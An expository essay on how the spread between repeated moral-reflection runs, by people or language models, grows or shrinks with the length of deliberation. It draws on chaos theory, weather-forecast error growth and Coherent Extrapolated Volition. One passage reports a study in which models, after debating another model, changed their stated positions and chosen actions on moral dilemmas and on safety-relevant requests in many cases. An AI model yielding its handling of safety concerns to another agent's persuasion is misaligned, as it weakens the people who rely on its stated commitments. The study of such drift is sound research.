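# How the spread of moral reflection's endpoints changes with the length of deliberation

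## What is measured when the same moral reflection is run many times?

Moral reflection is the process of re-examining one's moral opinions. People test a principle against cases, notice that two convictions clash, amend one of them and look again. Philosophers use the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state in which a person's principles and judgments about cases fit together after this kind of adjustment. The view a person reaches may depend partly on accident. The same person, starting with the same opinions, might have reached a different view if the question had been worded slightly differently, and another month of thought might have made the wording matter less or more.

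One can start the same reflection many times from almost the same place, stop each run after the same amount of deliberation, and record how far apart the conclusions are. Repeating this with longer reflections gives a curve of disagreement against length of deliberation.

A person can't repeat a moral reflection from the same starting point, so studies of humans can only roughly approximate this measurement. Researchers can restart a language model (a program trained to continue text, like those behind chatbots) as often as they like. No published study appears to have measured the full curve of how the spread of endpoints changes with the length of open-ended moral reflection. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) comes closest. It had committees of language models debate public policy, and its formula is used here.

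### Runs, states and endpoints

A *reflection run* is one process of moral deliberation by a person, a language model or a formal model, with a given starting point and length. The *length*, T, is the amount of deliberation in the run. The *state* is the moral position held at a given point in the run, and the *endpoint* is the state at T, where the run stops. The reflection may still be unfinished or mistaken at its endpoint.

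A *perturbation* is a small change to the starting point that should not matter morally. Shimao and colleagues used 20 versions of each policy scenario: the original wording, 10 rephrasings written by an AI, and 9 versions that differed only in formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same numbers, options and constraints. This matters because a rewording that adds a new consideration gives the runs a reason to differ. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) describes a more artificial change, a small shift in the model's internal activations, and presents it as a stress test that does not imitate prompt edits or other natural disturbances.

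Researchers also have to decide what counts as the state. In the policy experiment, five model agents deliberated for 20 rounds. In each round, every agent wrote an argument and gave numerical preferences over three options. The state was the average of the five sets of preferences. This average is convenient but discards a lot of information. Two groups with the same average count as identical even if one is unanimous and the other is bitterly split, or if they reached that average through opposite arguments.

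Measuring runs in finer detail can change the result. *Chaos in reason* (2026) followed pairs of runs in which a language model reasoned step by step, and compared the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it produces each next piece of text. At first the two runs produced the same text, so comparing only the text would have given a distance of zero, but their hidden states still differed slightly. Then one word fragment differed, and the distance between the hidden states jumped.

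Once the states are lists of numbers, *endpoint spread*, D(T), is the average distance between the endpoints of all pairs of runs. With R runs, and with $p_i(T)$ for the endpoint of run i,

$$D(T)=\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lVert p_i(T)-p_j(T)\rVert_2 .$$

The double bars stand for the straight-line distance between two lists, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. R runs make R(R−1)/2 pairs (190 for twenty runs), so the fraction in front turns the sum into an average.

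### Four runs at two lengths

In an invented case, a hospital has one kidney and three policies to choose from: give it to the patient who has waited longest, give it to the patient who would gain the most years of life, or draw lots. Four runs, A to D, start from slightly different wordings of the question. Each endpoint is a list of three weights, one for each policy in that order, that add up to 1.

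| Run | Endpoint at T = 2 rounds | Endpoint at T = 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) |
| B | (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) |
| C | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) |
| D | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |

After 20 rounds, A and C differ by 0.7 on the first policy, by 0.7 on the second, and not at all on the third, so the distance between them is √(0.49 + 0.49 + 0) ≈ 0.99. The same calculation gives the distances between the other pairs.

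| Pair | Distance at 2 rounds | Distance at 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| A and C | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| A and D | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| B and C | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| B and D | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| C and D | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| Average, D(T) | 0.16 | 0.71 |

Spread has grown more than fourfold, although the distance between A and B has not changed. Spread has a limit because no two runs can be further apart on this scale than √2 ≈ 1.41, the distance between runs that put all their weight on different policies.

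### The noise floor

Even if the four runs had started from the same wording, they might have reached different endpoints, because many language models pick their words partly by chance. The *noise floor* is the spread among runs with identical starts. The 0.71 in the example is hard to interpret without it. If identical reruns also lie 0.71 apart after 20 rounds, the example gives no evidence that the wording had an effect.

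In one half of their study, Shimao and colleagues eliminated variation between identical runs. They ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a single graphics processor, made it always choose the most probable next word fragment, and fixed every other source of chance. Repeating a whole 20-round committee then produced an identical record, so any spread among the 20 wordings had to come from the wordings. In the other half, they repeated the same prompt on commercial models over the internet. The repeats diverged even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove chance from word choice. They accept that these repeats are weaker evidence about how small differences grow, since the results vary even when the prompt doesn't.

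The floor, which is the spread among identical reruns, also changes with the length of deliberation. A chance difference in round 1 can affect everything after it, much as a rewording can. A fair comparison therefore uses perturbed runs and identical reruns of the same length, since a floor measured after one round can't be used to estimate the floor after twenty.

The nearest equivalent for people is to ask them the same question twice. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* reports a study in which participants rated the same six sacrificial dilemmas (cases in which harming one person would save others) twice, 6 to 8 days apart, on a seven-point scale. On average, 49% of participants changed their rating of a given dilemma, typically by about two points, and 14% moved across the midpoint. The correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.66, which was not unusual compared with repeat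 studies of other moral questions. This suggests that the instability is not peculiar to sacrificial dilemmas.

This is only a rough floor. It would be too high if some participants really changed their minds during the week, and too low if others remembered and repeated their first answer. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of choices between two patients who need the same kidney, helps with the first problem. It presented six of the choices twice within each of five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. A change of values is unlikely to explain why someone answers the same question differently in one sitting. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) repeated similar kidney choices on ten occasions over two weeks but varied the order of presentation, so its repeats mix the noise floor with the effect of a small perturbation.

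### How far one run travels

Spread is different from the distance between a run's endpoint and its own start, which Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked a model a question with no prior context, had it debate a model from another company, and asked the question again. The questions covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. When they measured the action the model chose when given a task instead of its stated position, the two rates were nearly equal, at 40.6% and 40.0%.

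A figure like 54.7% does not determine the spread, which also depends on whether different runs change the same answers. If many runs start with the same answers and all change the same 54.7% of them, they end in agreement and the spread is zero. If each answer instead changes independently with probability 0.547, two runs will disagree on about half the questions (2 × 0.547 × 0.453).

Two runs that start at the same point cannot end further apart than the sum of the distances they have travelled, so runs that hardly move cannot spread much. But runs can travel far without spreading. If all the students in a class begin as egoists and finish as utilitarians, they have travelled a long way with no spread at the end.

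### How long is a run?

The length of deliberation has no natural unit. Geng and colleagues measured conversations in rounds and reading in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Their texts were 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens long. Studies of people tend to use sessions or days, and a formal model may use the number of cases considered. Rounds also vary in size. Twenty rounds of a five-member committee contain 100 arguments, while ten rounds between two debaters contain about 20.

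The unit used to measure the length of deliberation can change the shape of the curve. Suppose that spread doubles with every round, and that the total number of tokens doubles too because the contributions keep getting longer. Spread then grows exponentially with rounds but linearly with tokens, so a claim that it grows "exponentially" is incomplete unless it states the unit. And if some runs are wordier than others, stopping them all at 10,000 tokens stops them in different rounds.

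There are two ways to get the points on the curve. One is to start separate runs for each length and stop them after 2, 5 or 20 rounds. The other is to let a single set of runs go on to 20 rounds and ask the participants for their positions along the way, which requires far fewer runs. The two methods agree if the questions don't affect the deliberation and the deliberation doesn't depend on when it is due to end, but neither condition can be safely assumed. For example, a committee that expects to report after 5 rounds may start compromising in round 4, while one with 20 rounds ahead of it is still airing objections.

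Shimao and colleagues had their agents state their preferences in every round and showed them a table of the committee's current state each time. This questioning was part of the process, so their curve describes committees that keep seeing their own votes. It may not describe committees that argue for 20 rounds and vote once. Researchers can avoid this problem with language models, though not with people, by copying the conversation at round 5, putting the question to the copy, discarding it and letting the original continue.

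### Why the curve matters

How the spread changes with the length of deliberation matters a good deal if someone plans to act on the outcome of idealized reflection. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should do so. In its simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one good sense Fred wants B. The proposal extends this to what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and if people had also grown up further together. The AI would extrapolate each person's wishes and act where they agree. Yudkowsky explained what extrapolation approximates by imagining giving someone new knowledge, having them think for a year, and looking at their opinions after fifty years of growing up. Both periods count as lengths of deliberation here, and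 they may not produce the same answer.

He used the word "spread" for cases where a person's extrapolated wishes become "unpredictable, intractable, or random". For example, you might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are truly random, fixed but unknown, or too hard to compute. This is close to D(T) but less precise. It has no formula (he called the quantity ad hoc), and it combines the noise floor, which comes from chance within the runs, with the effect of small unknown differences at the start. It also concerns one person's possible futures, while the proposal treats disagreement between people separately, as a lack of "coherence". His term "distance" refers to how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person's present self, which is closer to how far a run travels.

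In Yudkowsky's proposal, spread limits what the AI may do. He wanted the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide where spread is large. As spread grew, the case for bringing something about was to weaken much faster than the case for preventing something. If the whole extrapolation became too chaotic, the AI was to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, but never guess. He granted that enough spread would make the proposal fail, because one could no longer speak of what humanity "wanted".

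He did not assume that more reflection reduces spread. Someone unsure what kind of person to become may carry that doubt into a million later decisions. But someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person.

The 2004 essay also raises the possibility of several attractors, states that runs from many starting points converge on. Yudkowsky's concern there was that programmers' different definitions of extrapolation might lead to different stable results, though he was fairly relaxed about which one won, so long as it was a good place to live. In 2008 he applied the idea to extrapolating a human being. He explained that the word "coherent" was never a promise that a person's extrapolated wishes would be consistent with one another. In his proposal, the AI should act only on the wishes that are consistent, and where there are several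 attractors it should keep acceptable avenues open rather than choose between them itself.

An AI could not tell from D(T) alone when it is in that situation. In the kidney example, the four runs end 0.71 apart on average, with A and B close together and C and D each apart from the rest. The average would also be 0.71 if the runs formed two pairs, with identical endpoints within each pair and a distance of about 1.07 between the pairs. To know which avenues to keep open, the AI has to look at where the endpoints lie as well as their average distance.

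## What shapes can the curve take, and what produces each?

As reflection gets longer, the spread of its endpoints can rise, level off, fall, or rise and then fall. Quite different processes can produce the same shape, so we can't safely infer from exponential growth that the reflection is chaotic, from levelling off that something limits the divergence, or from falling spread that the runs are approaching an attractor.

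We can use five simple processes to see where the inferences fail and what to measure instead. Much of the relevant research comes from weather forecasting, where meteorologists have compared forecasts from slightly different starting conditions since the 1960s. Nobody has shown that moral reflection follows any of the equations below, but we can use them to calculate the whole curve for each process and see which curves look alike.

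### Chaos

In a chaotic process, tiny differences between runs grow exponentially on average, although the runs all stay within a limited region. The *Lyapunov exponent*, λ, is the long-run average rate of this growth for infinitesimally small differences. While the spread is small,

$$D(T)\approx D_0\,e^{\lambda T},$$

where $D_0$ is the start gap, the spread that the perturbation creates at the beginning. If λ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per round, the spread doubles every round.

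Doubling soon runs out of room. A start gap of 0.001 would grow past 2 in eleven rounds, but two runs in the kidney example can't be more than 1.41 apart. Growth usually stops well before such a limit. Once two runs have lost all resemblance to each other, they are like two states picked at random from those the process visits, and further deliberation doesn't push them further apart on average. This levelling off is *saturation*. The logistic equation covers both stages:

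$$\frac{dD}{dT}=\lambda D\left(1-\frac{D}{D_\infty}\right).$$

Here $D_\infty$ is the ceiling. When D is far below it, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. At half the ceiling, the spread grows at half its original percentage rate, and at the ceiling it stops growing. The solution is

$$\frac{D}{D_\infty-D}=\frac{D_0}{D_\infty-D_0}\,e^{\lambda T}.$$

With λ = ln 2 and a ceiling of 0.5, two different start gaps give these curves:

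| Round | Spread from a start gap of 0.001 | Spread from a start gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.070 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.198 |
| 9 | 0.253 | 0.456 |
| 12 | 0.446 | 0.494 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The spread reaches half its ceiling when the left side of the solution equals 1. That takes about 9.0 rounds (log₂ 499) starting from the smaller gap and about 5.6 rounds (log₂ 49) starting from the larger one.

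The meteorologist Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, tested this equation on real forecasts. The European Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasts issued forecasts every day for up to ten days ahead, and Lorenz took 100 days of them from the winter of 1980–81. Each day had several forecasts, made one day before, two days before and so on, which differed slightly. He treated these as runs of one model from similar starts and measured how far apart they moved, using the height at which air pressure falls to 500 millibars.

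The smallest differences, about 25 metres, took around 3.5 days to double, and larger ones grew more slowly. The best-fitting logistic curve had a ceiling of 110 metres and a doubling time of 2.4 days for very small differences. Differences of 25 metres took longer to double because they were already almost a quarter of the way to the ceiling. The curves for different starting differences were nearly the same curve shifted sideways.

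A good logistic fit is still weak evidence about what happens inside the process. *When is logistic error growth a spectral reduction?* (Peña, 2026) gives an example in which the total error has two parts with equal ceilings, representing weather patterns of different sizes. The total follows the logistic curve exactly when both parts grow in step. It also does so when one part is about 70% of the way to its ceiling, and the other about 30%, by the time the total is halfway. Similarly, in moral reflection, views on medical rationing could diverge almost completely before views on animals had diverged much, and the combined curve would look the same as if both had diverged at the same pace.

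### Random drift

Suppose that a run's state is a single number, such as the weight it gives to drawing lots, and that each round shifts this number by a random amount:

$$x(t+1)=x(t)+\text{noise}.$$

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 and is independent in the two runs, each round adds 2 × 0.05² to the variance of the difference between them. After T rounds, the difference between two runs with identical starts has a standard deviation of 0.05√(2T). That is 0.07 after one round, 0.14 after four and 0.28 after sixteen, so the spread doubles when the reflection is four times as long. The average distance, D(T), is about 0.8 times these figures if the noise follows a bell curve.

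The process is not unstable, because a starting gap of 0.001 between the runs always adds just 0.001 to their difference. If both runs received the same random shifts, they would stay exactly 0.001 apart.

The drift can't continue indefinitely if the weight has to stay between 0 and 1. If runs bounce back whenever they reach either limit, each run eventually becomes equally likely to be anywhere in the range, and the average distance between two runs settles at 1/3. The curve then plateaus, although the process isn't chaotic and doesn't favour any particular view.

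Chaos and drift can also occur in the same process. In *Detecting barriers to transport*, Boffetta, Lacorata and colleagues describe pairs of particles in a moving fluid. Two particles much closer together than the width of an eddy typically separate exponentially. Once they are much further apart than that width, unrelated currents carry them, and the distance between them grows as the square root of time. Boffetta and colleagues warn that in most realistic cases neither stage is cleanly visible, because the particles start too far apart to show the exponential stage and the container is too small to show the square-root stage. A twenty-round debate that starts from reworded prompts may well have both problems.

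### A pull toward one attractor, with noise

Suppose that all runs are drawn toward a single attractor at 0. Each round removes a fifth of a run's distance from it but also adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1:

$$x(t+1)=0.8\,x(t)+\text{noise}.$$

The difference between two runs also shrinks by a fifth each round, which multiplies its variance, V, by 0.64. Independent noise adds 0.01 to V from each run. The variance stops changing when V = 0.64V + 0.02, which gives V ≈ 0.056 and a typical difference of about 0.24.

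| Rounds | Typical difference, identical starts | Typical difference, starts 1 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The same process therefore drives close starting points apart and brings distant ones together. If moral reflection worked like this, two copies of a model given slightly different wordings would drift apart, while a committed utilitarian and libertarian would move closer. Whether a study found that reflection increases or reduces disagreement would then depend on how far apart its subjects started.

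The height of the plateau doesn't show whether noise or chaos produced the curve either. Bach, Crisan and Ghil (2024), in *Forecast error growth*, show that when two runs are independent draws from the same distribution, the expected squared distance between them is twice the variance of a single run, whether noise or chaos made them independent. In the example, a single run has a variance of 0.028 and the difference has a variance of 0.056. The plateau's height measures how spread out the endpoints are, and either kind of process can produce a wide or narrow spread.

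The traditional explanation for irregular data is a linear rule with random disturbances, like the one above. Schreiber, in *Interdisciplinary application of nonlinear time series methods*, criticizes researchers who claimed to find chaos in hearts, brains and financial markets after more or less assuming it would be there. He also warns that data which don't fit a linear rule need not come from a deterministic process, because they may come from a nonlinear one with noise.

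### Several attractors

With more than one attractor, the starting point can decide where a run ends. The *basin* of an attractor is the set of starts that lead to it. A simple example has attractors at 0 and 1:

$$x(t+1)=3x(t)^2-2x(t)^3.$$

Suppose x is the weight given to saving the most years of life, and 1 − x the weight given to time spent waiting. Runs that start below 0.5 end at 0, and runs that start above it end at 1. A run that starts at exactly 0.5 stays there, but any small departure from 0.5 grows by half each round.

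For example, two pairs of runs might each start 0.02 apart, one pair at 0.49 and 0.51, on opposite sides of the basin boundary, and the other at 0.51 and 0.53, both just to one side of it.

| Round | Distance, starts at 0.49 and 0.51 | Distance, starts at 0.51 and 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

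For the first four rounds the two pairs are almost indistinguishable, and the members of each move apart nearly exponentially. Then the members of one pair become completely opposed, while those of the other come to agree. No run in this example is chaotic, since each settles permanently.

The average over many pairs can hide this division. If 17 of 20 runs start just above the boundary and 3 start just below it, then 3 × 17 = 51 of the 190 pairs end up at a distance of 1 and the other 139 at 0. The mean distance rises from less than 0.02 to 0.27, while the median falls to zero. Reporting either figure alone would be misleading.

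How often a small perturbation changes the outcome depends on the shape of the boundary. Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) showed that systems with several attractors commonly require very accurate knowledge of the start to predict the final state, and they related this difficulty to the geometry of the boundary. If the boundary is smooth, the share of starts within a distance ε of it is proportional to ε. If it is fractal, meaning that it has fine structure however closely one looks, the share falls more slowly:

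$$f(\varepsilon)\sim\varepsilon^{\alpha},\qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

*Strong-field gravitational lensing by black holes* (2019) works through a standard example with α ≈ 0.37. At that value, making the perturbation ten times smaller reduces the share of uncertain starts only by a factor of 2.3, and cutting that share to a tenth requires a perturbation about 500 times smaller. McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) argued that fractal boundaries should be common in typical dynamical systems. *Frustration induced transient chaos, fractal and riddled basins* (2019) describes a more extreme case in coupled oscillators, where basins are "riddled" and the final state remains uncertain even when the start is precisely defined.

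Random noise can also push a settled run across a boundary into another basin. Suppose there are two attractors and each run has a 1% chance per round of switching between them. Two runs that start at the same attractor have a 28% chance of being at different ones after 20 rounds, and an almost exactly 50% chance after 200. The basins would therefore look permanent if the experiment ended too early to show that the starting point eventually hardly matters.

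### Transient growth

In *transient growth*, differences rise temporarily in a process that brings the runs together in the end. It requires at least two quantities that influence each other. Suppose that two runs differ in how they judge the kidney case (the first entry below) and in a general principle, such as how much to favour the young (the second entry). Each round, the differences change according to

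$$\begin{pmatrix}\text{case}\\ \text{principle}\end{pmatrix}_{t+1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&4\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\text{case}\\ \text{principle}\end{pmatrix}_{t}.$$

Each round halves both differences, but it also adds four times the round's starting difference on the principle to the difference about the case. Suppose the runs start with a difference of (0, 1), meaning that they agree about the case and differ by 1 on the principle. The difference is (4, 0.5) after one round, (4, 0.25) after two and (3, 0.125) after three, and it keeps falling to about (0.08, 0.001) by round 10. Stopping the experiment after two rounds would therefore show a difference of 4 about the case, while stopping after ten would show near-complete agreement.

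The direction of the perturbation matters as much as its size. If the runs start at (1, 0), differing only about the case, their difference halves every round.

The usual test of stability, which checks a matrix's eigenvalues, misses this effect. Eigenvalues are the growth factors along special directions that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. Both eigenvalues here are 0.5, so every small difference eventually dies out. If the special directions are perpendicular, differences shrink from the start, but otherwise they can grow first. *Bounds on transient instability for complex ecosystems* (2015) applies this to animal and plant populations, which can move further from equilibrium for a while after a disturbance even if they are stable in the long run.

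The temporary growth can be enormous. In fluid experiments, smooth flows had long been known to become turbulent even though the eigenvalue test often failed to predict it. Trefethen and colleagues addressed this mismatch in *Hydrodynamic Stability Without Eigenvalues* and found that small disturbances could grow by a factor of around 100,000 even though every basic pattern of disturbance decays steadily. Growth on that scale can have permanent effects if the process has other attractors, because it may carry a run into another basin before the decay sets in.

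Chaos can also be temporary. In *transient chaos*, runs move irregularly and separate as chaotic runs do, until they settle onto a simpler attractor. Kaplan and Yorke (1979), in *Preturbulence*, found a related regime in a simple fluid model at settings just short of those that produce lasting chaos. If all the runs end at the same fixed point, their spread rises, may stay high for a while, and then falls to zero as the runs settle one after another. If they end at different fixed points, some of the spread remains.

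### Why the shape alone is not enough

The basin example shows that growth can be nearly exponential without chaos. Lorenz (2005), in *A look at some details of the growth of initial uncertainties*, also found early growth without chaos in a weather model with three variables. At one setting the model is chaotic, and randomly chosen perturbations grew about fourfold before settling into the steady exponential rate. At a slightly different setting the model repeats itself every 78 days and is not chaotic, but random perturbations still grew rapidly at first.

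Chaos can also occur without a visible exponential stage. Lorenz noted that when the start gap is realistically large, growth may begin to slow down just as the rapid early stage ends, which leaves no exponential stretch in between. Noise can hide it as well. In the model of Bach and colleagues, where the noise scales with the error, strong enough noise makes the curve bend downward from the very beginning. (Their fits to real weather forecasts never came close to that point.)

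Plateaus are even less informative about their cause, because the spread levels off in chaotic runs, in runs that drift within limits, in runs that noise scatters around one attractor, and in runs that divide between two. A flat stretch may also be temporary. When Lorenz perturbed one starting state of his chaotic model in 1,000 ways, the differences doubled about every four days for several weeks. After day 80 they stopped growing for two months, resumed briefly, stopped again, and then returned to their earlier rate. Other starting states gave different curves, some with no interruption. Researchers studying one moral question could mistake such a pause for the ceiling.

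Falling spread doesn't rule out chaos, because chaotic runs that start further apart than their ceiling will on average move closer together. Under the logistic equation with the ceiling of 0.5 used above, a starting gap of 0.8 shrinks to 0.62 after one round and 0.55 after two. A chaotic system can also have an attractor. Lorenz describes a climate as an attractor, meaning the set of weather states that keep recurring, and the weather moves among those states chaotically. Similarly, a person might keep returning to the same few egalitarian views for the rest of their life but never settle on one, and their position at any moment might be unpredictable.

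One process can also have both regular and chaotic attractors. Lamb and Le (2025), in *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons*, simulated two connected model neurons, neither of which is chaotic alone at the chosen settings. Together they have one regular attractor and one chaotic attractor, with a fractal boundary between the basins. Some pairs of runs that start almost identically therefore end up on different attractors, so that one stays regular while the other stays chaotic.

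### What happens when the start gap shrinks?

A better way to separate these explanations is to repeat the experiment with smaller perturbations and see how the whole curve changes. The processes differ in how high the curve goes and when it reaches that height.

For chaos, the logistic solution gives the time at which spread reaches half its ceiling:

$$T_{1/2}=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(\frac{D_\infty}{D_0}-1\right)\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{D_\infty}{D_0}.$$

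The timing of the rise depends on the logarithm of the start gap, so making the gap ten times smaller delays the rise by ln 10/λ, or about 3.3 rounds when spread doubles every round. The ceiling doesn't change. Start gaps of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 reach half the ceiling after 5.6, 9.0 and 12.3 rounds. Lorenz found the same sideways shift between curves in the European forecasts.

With transient growth, by contrast, a starting gap ten times smaller makes every point on the curve ten times lower and leaves the peak in the same round, because the matrix equation is linear. In the example, a start of (0, 0.1) peaks at about 0.4 instead of 4. The curve for a single attractor without noise scales the same way, but it only falls.

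With several attractors, a smaller perturbation usually means fewer pairs straddle a boundary. In the basin example, suppose researchers use many moral questions, with starting states spread evenly between 0 and 1. About 2% of pairs end at different attractors when the starting gap is 0.02, but only about 0.2% do when it is 0.002, so the final average is ten times lower. With a fractal boundary, the drop is much slower, and if α is close to zero, the drop may be too small to detect.

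Results from a single evenly balanced question can be mistaken for chaos. If the unperturbed start sits exactly on the boundary, about half of the perturbed runs will go each way, however small the perturbation is. Making the initial gap ten times smaller then delays the final spread by about 5.7 rounds without changing its size, as it would under chaos. Using many questions helps, since few of them will be so finely balanced. Perturbing the runs again after they have separated also helps. If they have settled at different fixed points, the new difference dies out, whereas in lasting chaos it grows again.

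Noise makes the start gap irrelevant once the gap is small enough. With a single noisy attractor or random drift, runs from very close starts follow the same curve as identical reruns. Chaos combined with noise is harder to recognize. Dalcher and Kalnay (1987), in *Error growth and predictability in operational ECMWF forecasts*, extended the logistic equation to include a steady source of error:

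$$\frac{dv}{dT}=(\alpha v+s)\left(1-\frac{v}{v_\infty}\right).$$

Here v is the squared distance between two states, and α is the growth rate of small squared distances (a different quantity from the α in the formula for basin boundaries). The term s originally stood for flaws in the forecasting model. In reflection runs it can stand for the squared distance that chance adds each round. Well below the ceiling, the solution is

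$$v(T)=\left(v_0+\frac{s}{\alpha}\right)e^{\alpha T}-\frac{s}{\alpha}.$$

The initial squared distance, $v_0$, now matters only in comparison with s/α. Suppose again that distances double every round, which makes α = 2 ln 2, and that s/α = 0.0001, so that the noise has about the same effect as a start gap of 0.01. Runs then take the following times to move 0.1 apart:

| Start gap | Without noise | With noise |
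|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.3 rounds | 2.8 rounds |
| 0.001 | 6.6 rounds | 3.3 rounds |
| 0 | never | 3.3 rounds |

With noise, reducing the start gap from 0.01 to 0.001 delays the separation by only half a round, and reducing it further adds almost no delay. The process is chaotic and is amplifying its own noise, but a researcher who saw this result might conclude that it isn't chaotic. *Final state sensitivity in noisy chaotic scattering* (2021) describes the equivalent result for outcomes instead of distances, in which some starts have an uncertain outcome even when the start is known exactly.

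The remedy is to remove the noise where possible, as Shimao and colleagues did in half of their study. If identical starts then no longer separate but perturbed ones still do, and a smaller perturbation delays the separation, the case for chaos is much stronger. Where the noise can't be removed, it is risky to divide a curve into the part due to the start and the part due to other errors. *Interpreting Forecast Error Growth and Saturation Curves* (2015) warns that the usual way of doing this for weather forecasts can be ambiguous, because the result depends on how the error is defined and divided.

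Even without noise, the constant delay of 3.3 rounds assumes that small differences grow at the same rate whatever their size. They may not. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains an argument that Lorenz made about the atmosphere in 1969. Errors in the position of a storm system double in about three days, errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds double faster still. Small errors spread upward to the larger patterns. Suppose that a model forecasts storms seven days ahead and that halving the size of its grid adds half as much time again. The next halving adds only a quarter of the original seven days, and so on:

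$$7\times\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots\right)=14\text{ days}.$$

Improving the starting data would not extend the forecast past 14 days unless the data became perfect. Palmer notes that nobody has proved whether the equations of fluid motion have this property.

Moral reflection might have a similar structure. A changed word could quickly alter a sentence, which would more slowly alter an argument, which would alter a principle more slowly still. Each further reduction in the difference between starting points would then add fewer rounds of agreement than the last. This is only an analogy, but it does mean that these diminishing gains are compatible with strong sensitivity to the starting point.

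Weather researchers have used the size of the perturbation to tell models apart. Palmer describes a 2023 comparison by Tobias Selz and George Craig of physics-based forecasting models and an AI model, Pangu. They first used differences about as large as the real uncertainty in weather observations, then divided those differences by 1,000. With the reduced differences, small-scale errors grew rapidly in the physics-based models, but the AI model didn't reproduce that growth. A language model used as a stand-in for human reflection could fail in a similar way, matching people's divergence at one size of perturbation but not at another.

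The table lists the processes that can produce each shape and the signs that help distinguish them. "Smaller gap" means repeating the experiment with a start gap one-tenth the size.

| Shape of D(T) | Candidate processes | Distinguishing sign |
|---|---|---|
| Rises faster and faster, then levels off | Chaos; a nearby basin boundary | Chaos: a smaller gap delays the rise but leaves the plateau unchanged. Basins: endpoints form clusters, and over many questions a smaller gap lowers the plateau. |
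| Rises more and more slowly, then levels off | One attractor with noise; drift within limits; chaos with a large start gap or strong noise | Attractor or drift: identical reruns follow the same curve, and without noise the growth disappears. Chaos: without noise, a smaller gap reveals an exponential stage. |
| Rises as the square root of T | Random drift | Four times the length gives twice the spread, and identical reruns spread equally. |
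| Falls to zero | One attractor without noise | A smaller gap lowers the whole curve in proportion. |
| Falls to a plateau above zero | One attractor with noise, or chaos, with starts further apart than the plateau | Closer starts rise to the same plateau. Without noise, the plateau vanishes for the attractor and remains for chaos. |
| Rises, then falls | Transient growth; transient chaos; a start near a basin boundary | Transient growth: a smaller gap lowers the peak in proportion without delaying it. Transient chaos: the peak comes later at a similar height, if the chaos lasts long enough. Basin boundary: some other pairs from the same question part for good. |
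| Mean rises while median falls | Several attractors | Most pairs agree closely, and the rest are far apart. |

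## How is the rate of separation estimated?

The formulas for chaos above assume that the Lyapunov exponent λ is known. A researcher has to estimate it from the distances between reflection runs. The methods come mostly from physics, where researchers usually have either the equations of a process or a very long record of it. Neither is available for a deliberation, so only some of the methods apply.

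### The two limits in the definition

For two runs that lie a distance d(0) apart at the start and d(T) apart after T rounds, the exponent is

$$\lambda=\lim_{T\to\infty}\ \lim_{d(0)\to 0}\ \frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{d(T)}{d(0)} .$$

The inner limit takes the starting gap to zero, and the outer limit then takes the number of rounds to infinity. Small gaps double every (ln 2)/λ rounds if λ is positive and halve every (ln 2)/|λ| rounds if it is negative.

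The gap has to shrink first, as Schreiber explains, because runs with a fixed gap between them eventually saturate. A standard test case, the logistic map, shows how much difference this makes:

$$x(t+1)=4\,x(t)\,\bigl(1-x(t)\bigr).$$

This rule is chaotic, with λ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and it keeps x between 0 and 1, so two runs that start 0.001 apart can never be more than 1 apart. After 20 rounds, the estimate (1/T) ln(d(T)/d(0)) therefore can't exceed ln(1000)/20 ≈ 0.35, about half the correct value. Longer runs make the estimate worse unless the starting gap shrinks too. With the same starting gap, it can't exceed 0.035 after 200 rounds.

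Noise causes the opposite problem. If the two runs receive different noise, they separate even from identical starts. As d(0) goes to zero, d(T) stays above zero, so the exponent becomes infinite. One remedy Schreiber describes is to give both runs the same noise, so that the exponent measures only the instability of the process's own rule. For the noisy attractor in the previous section, which removes a fifth of a run's distance each round, the exponent is then ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22. For random drift without limits, it is exactly 0. A researcher can give both runs the same noise in a formal model by reusing the random numbers, but can't do this with people.

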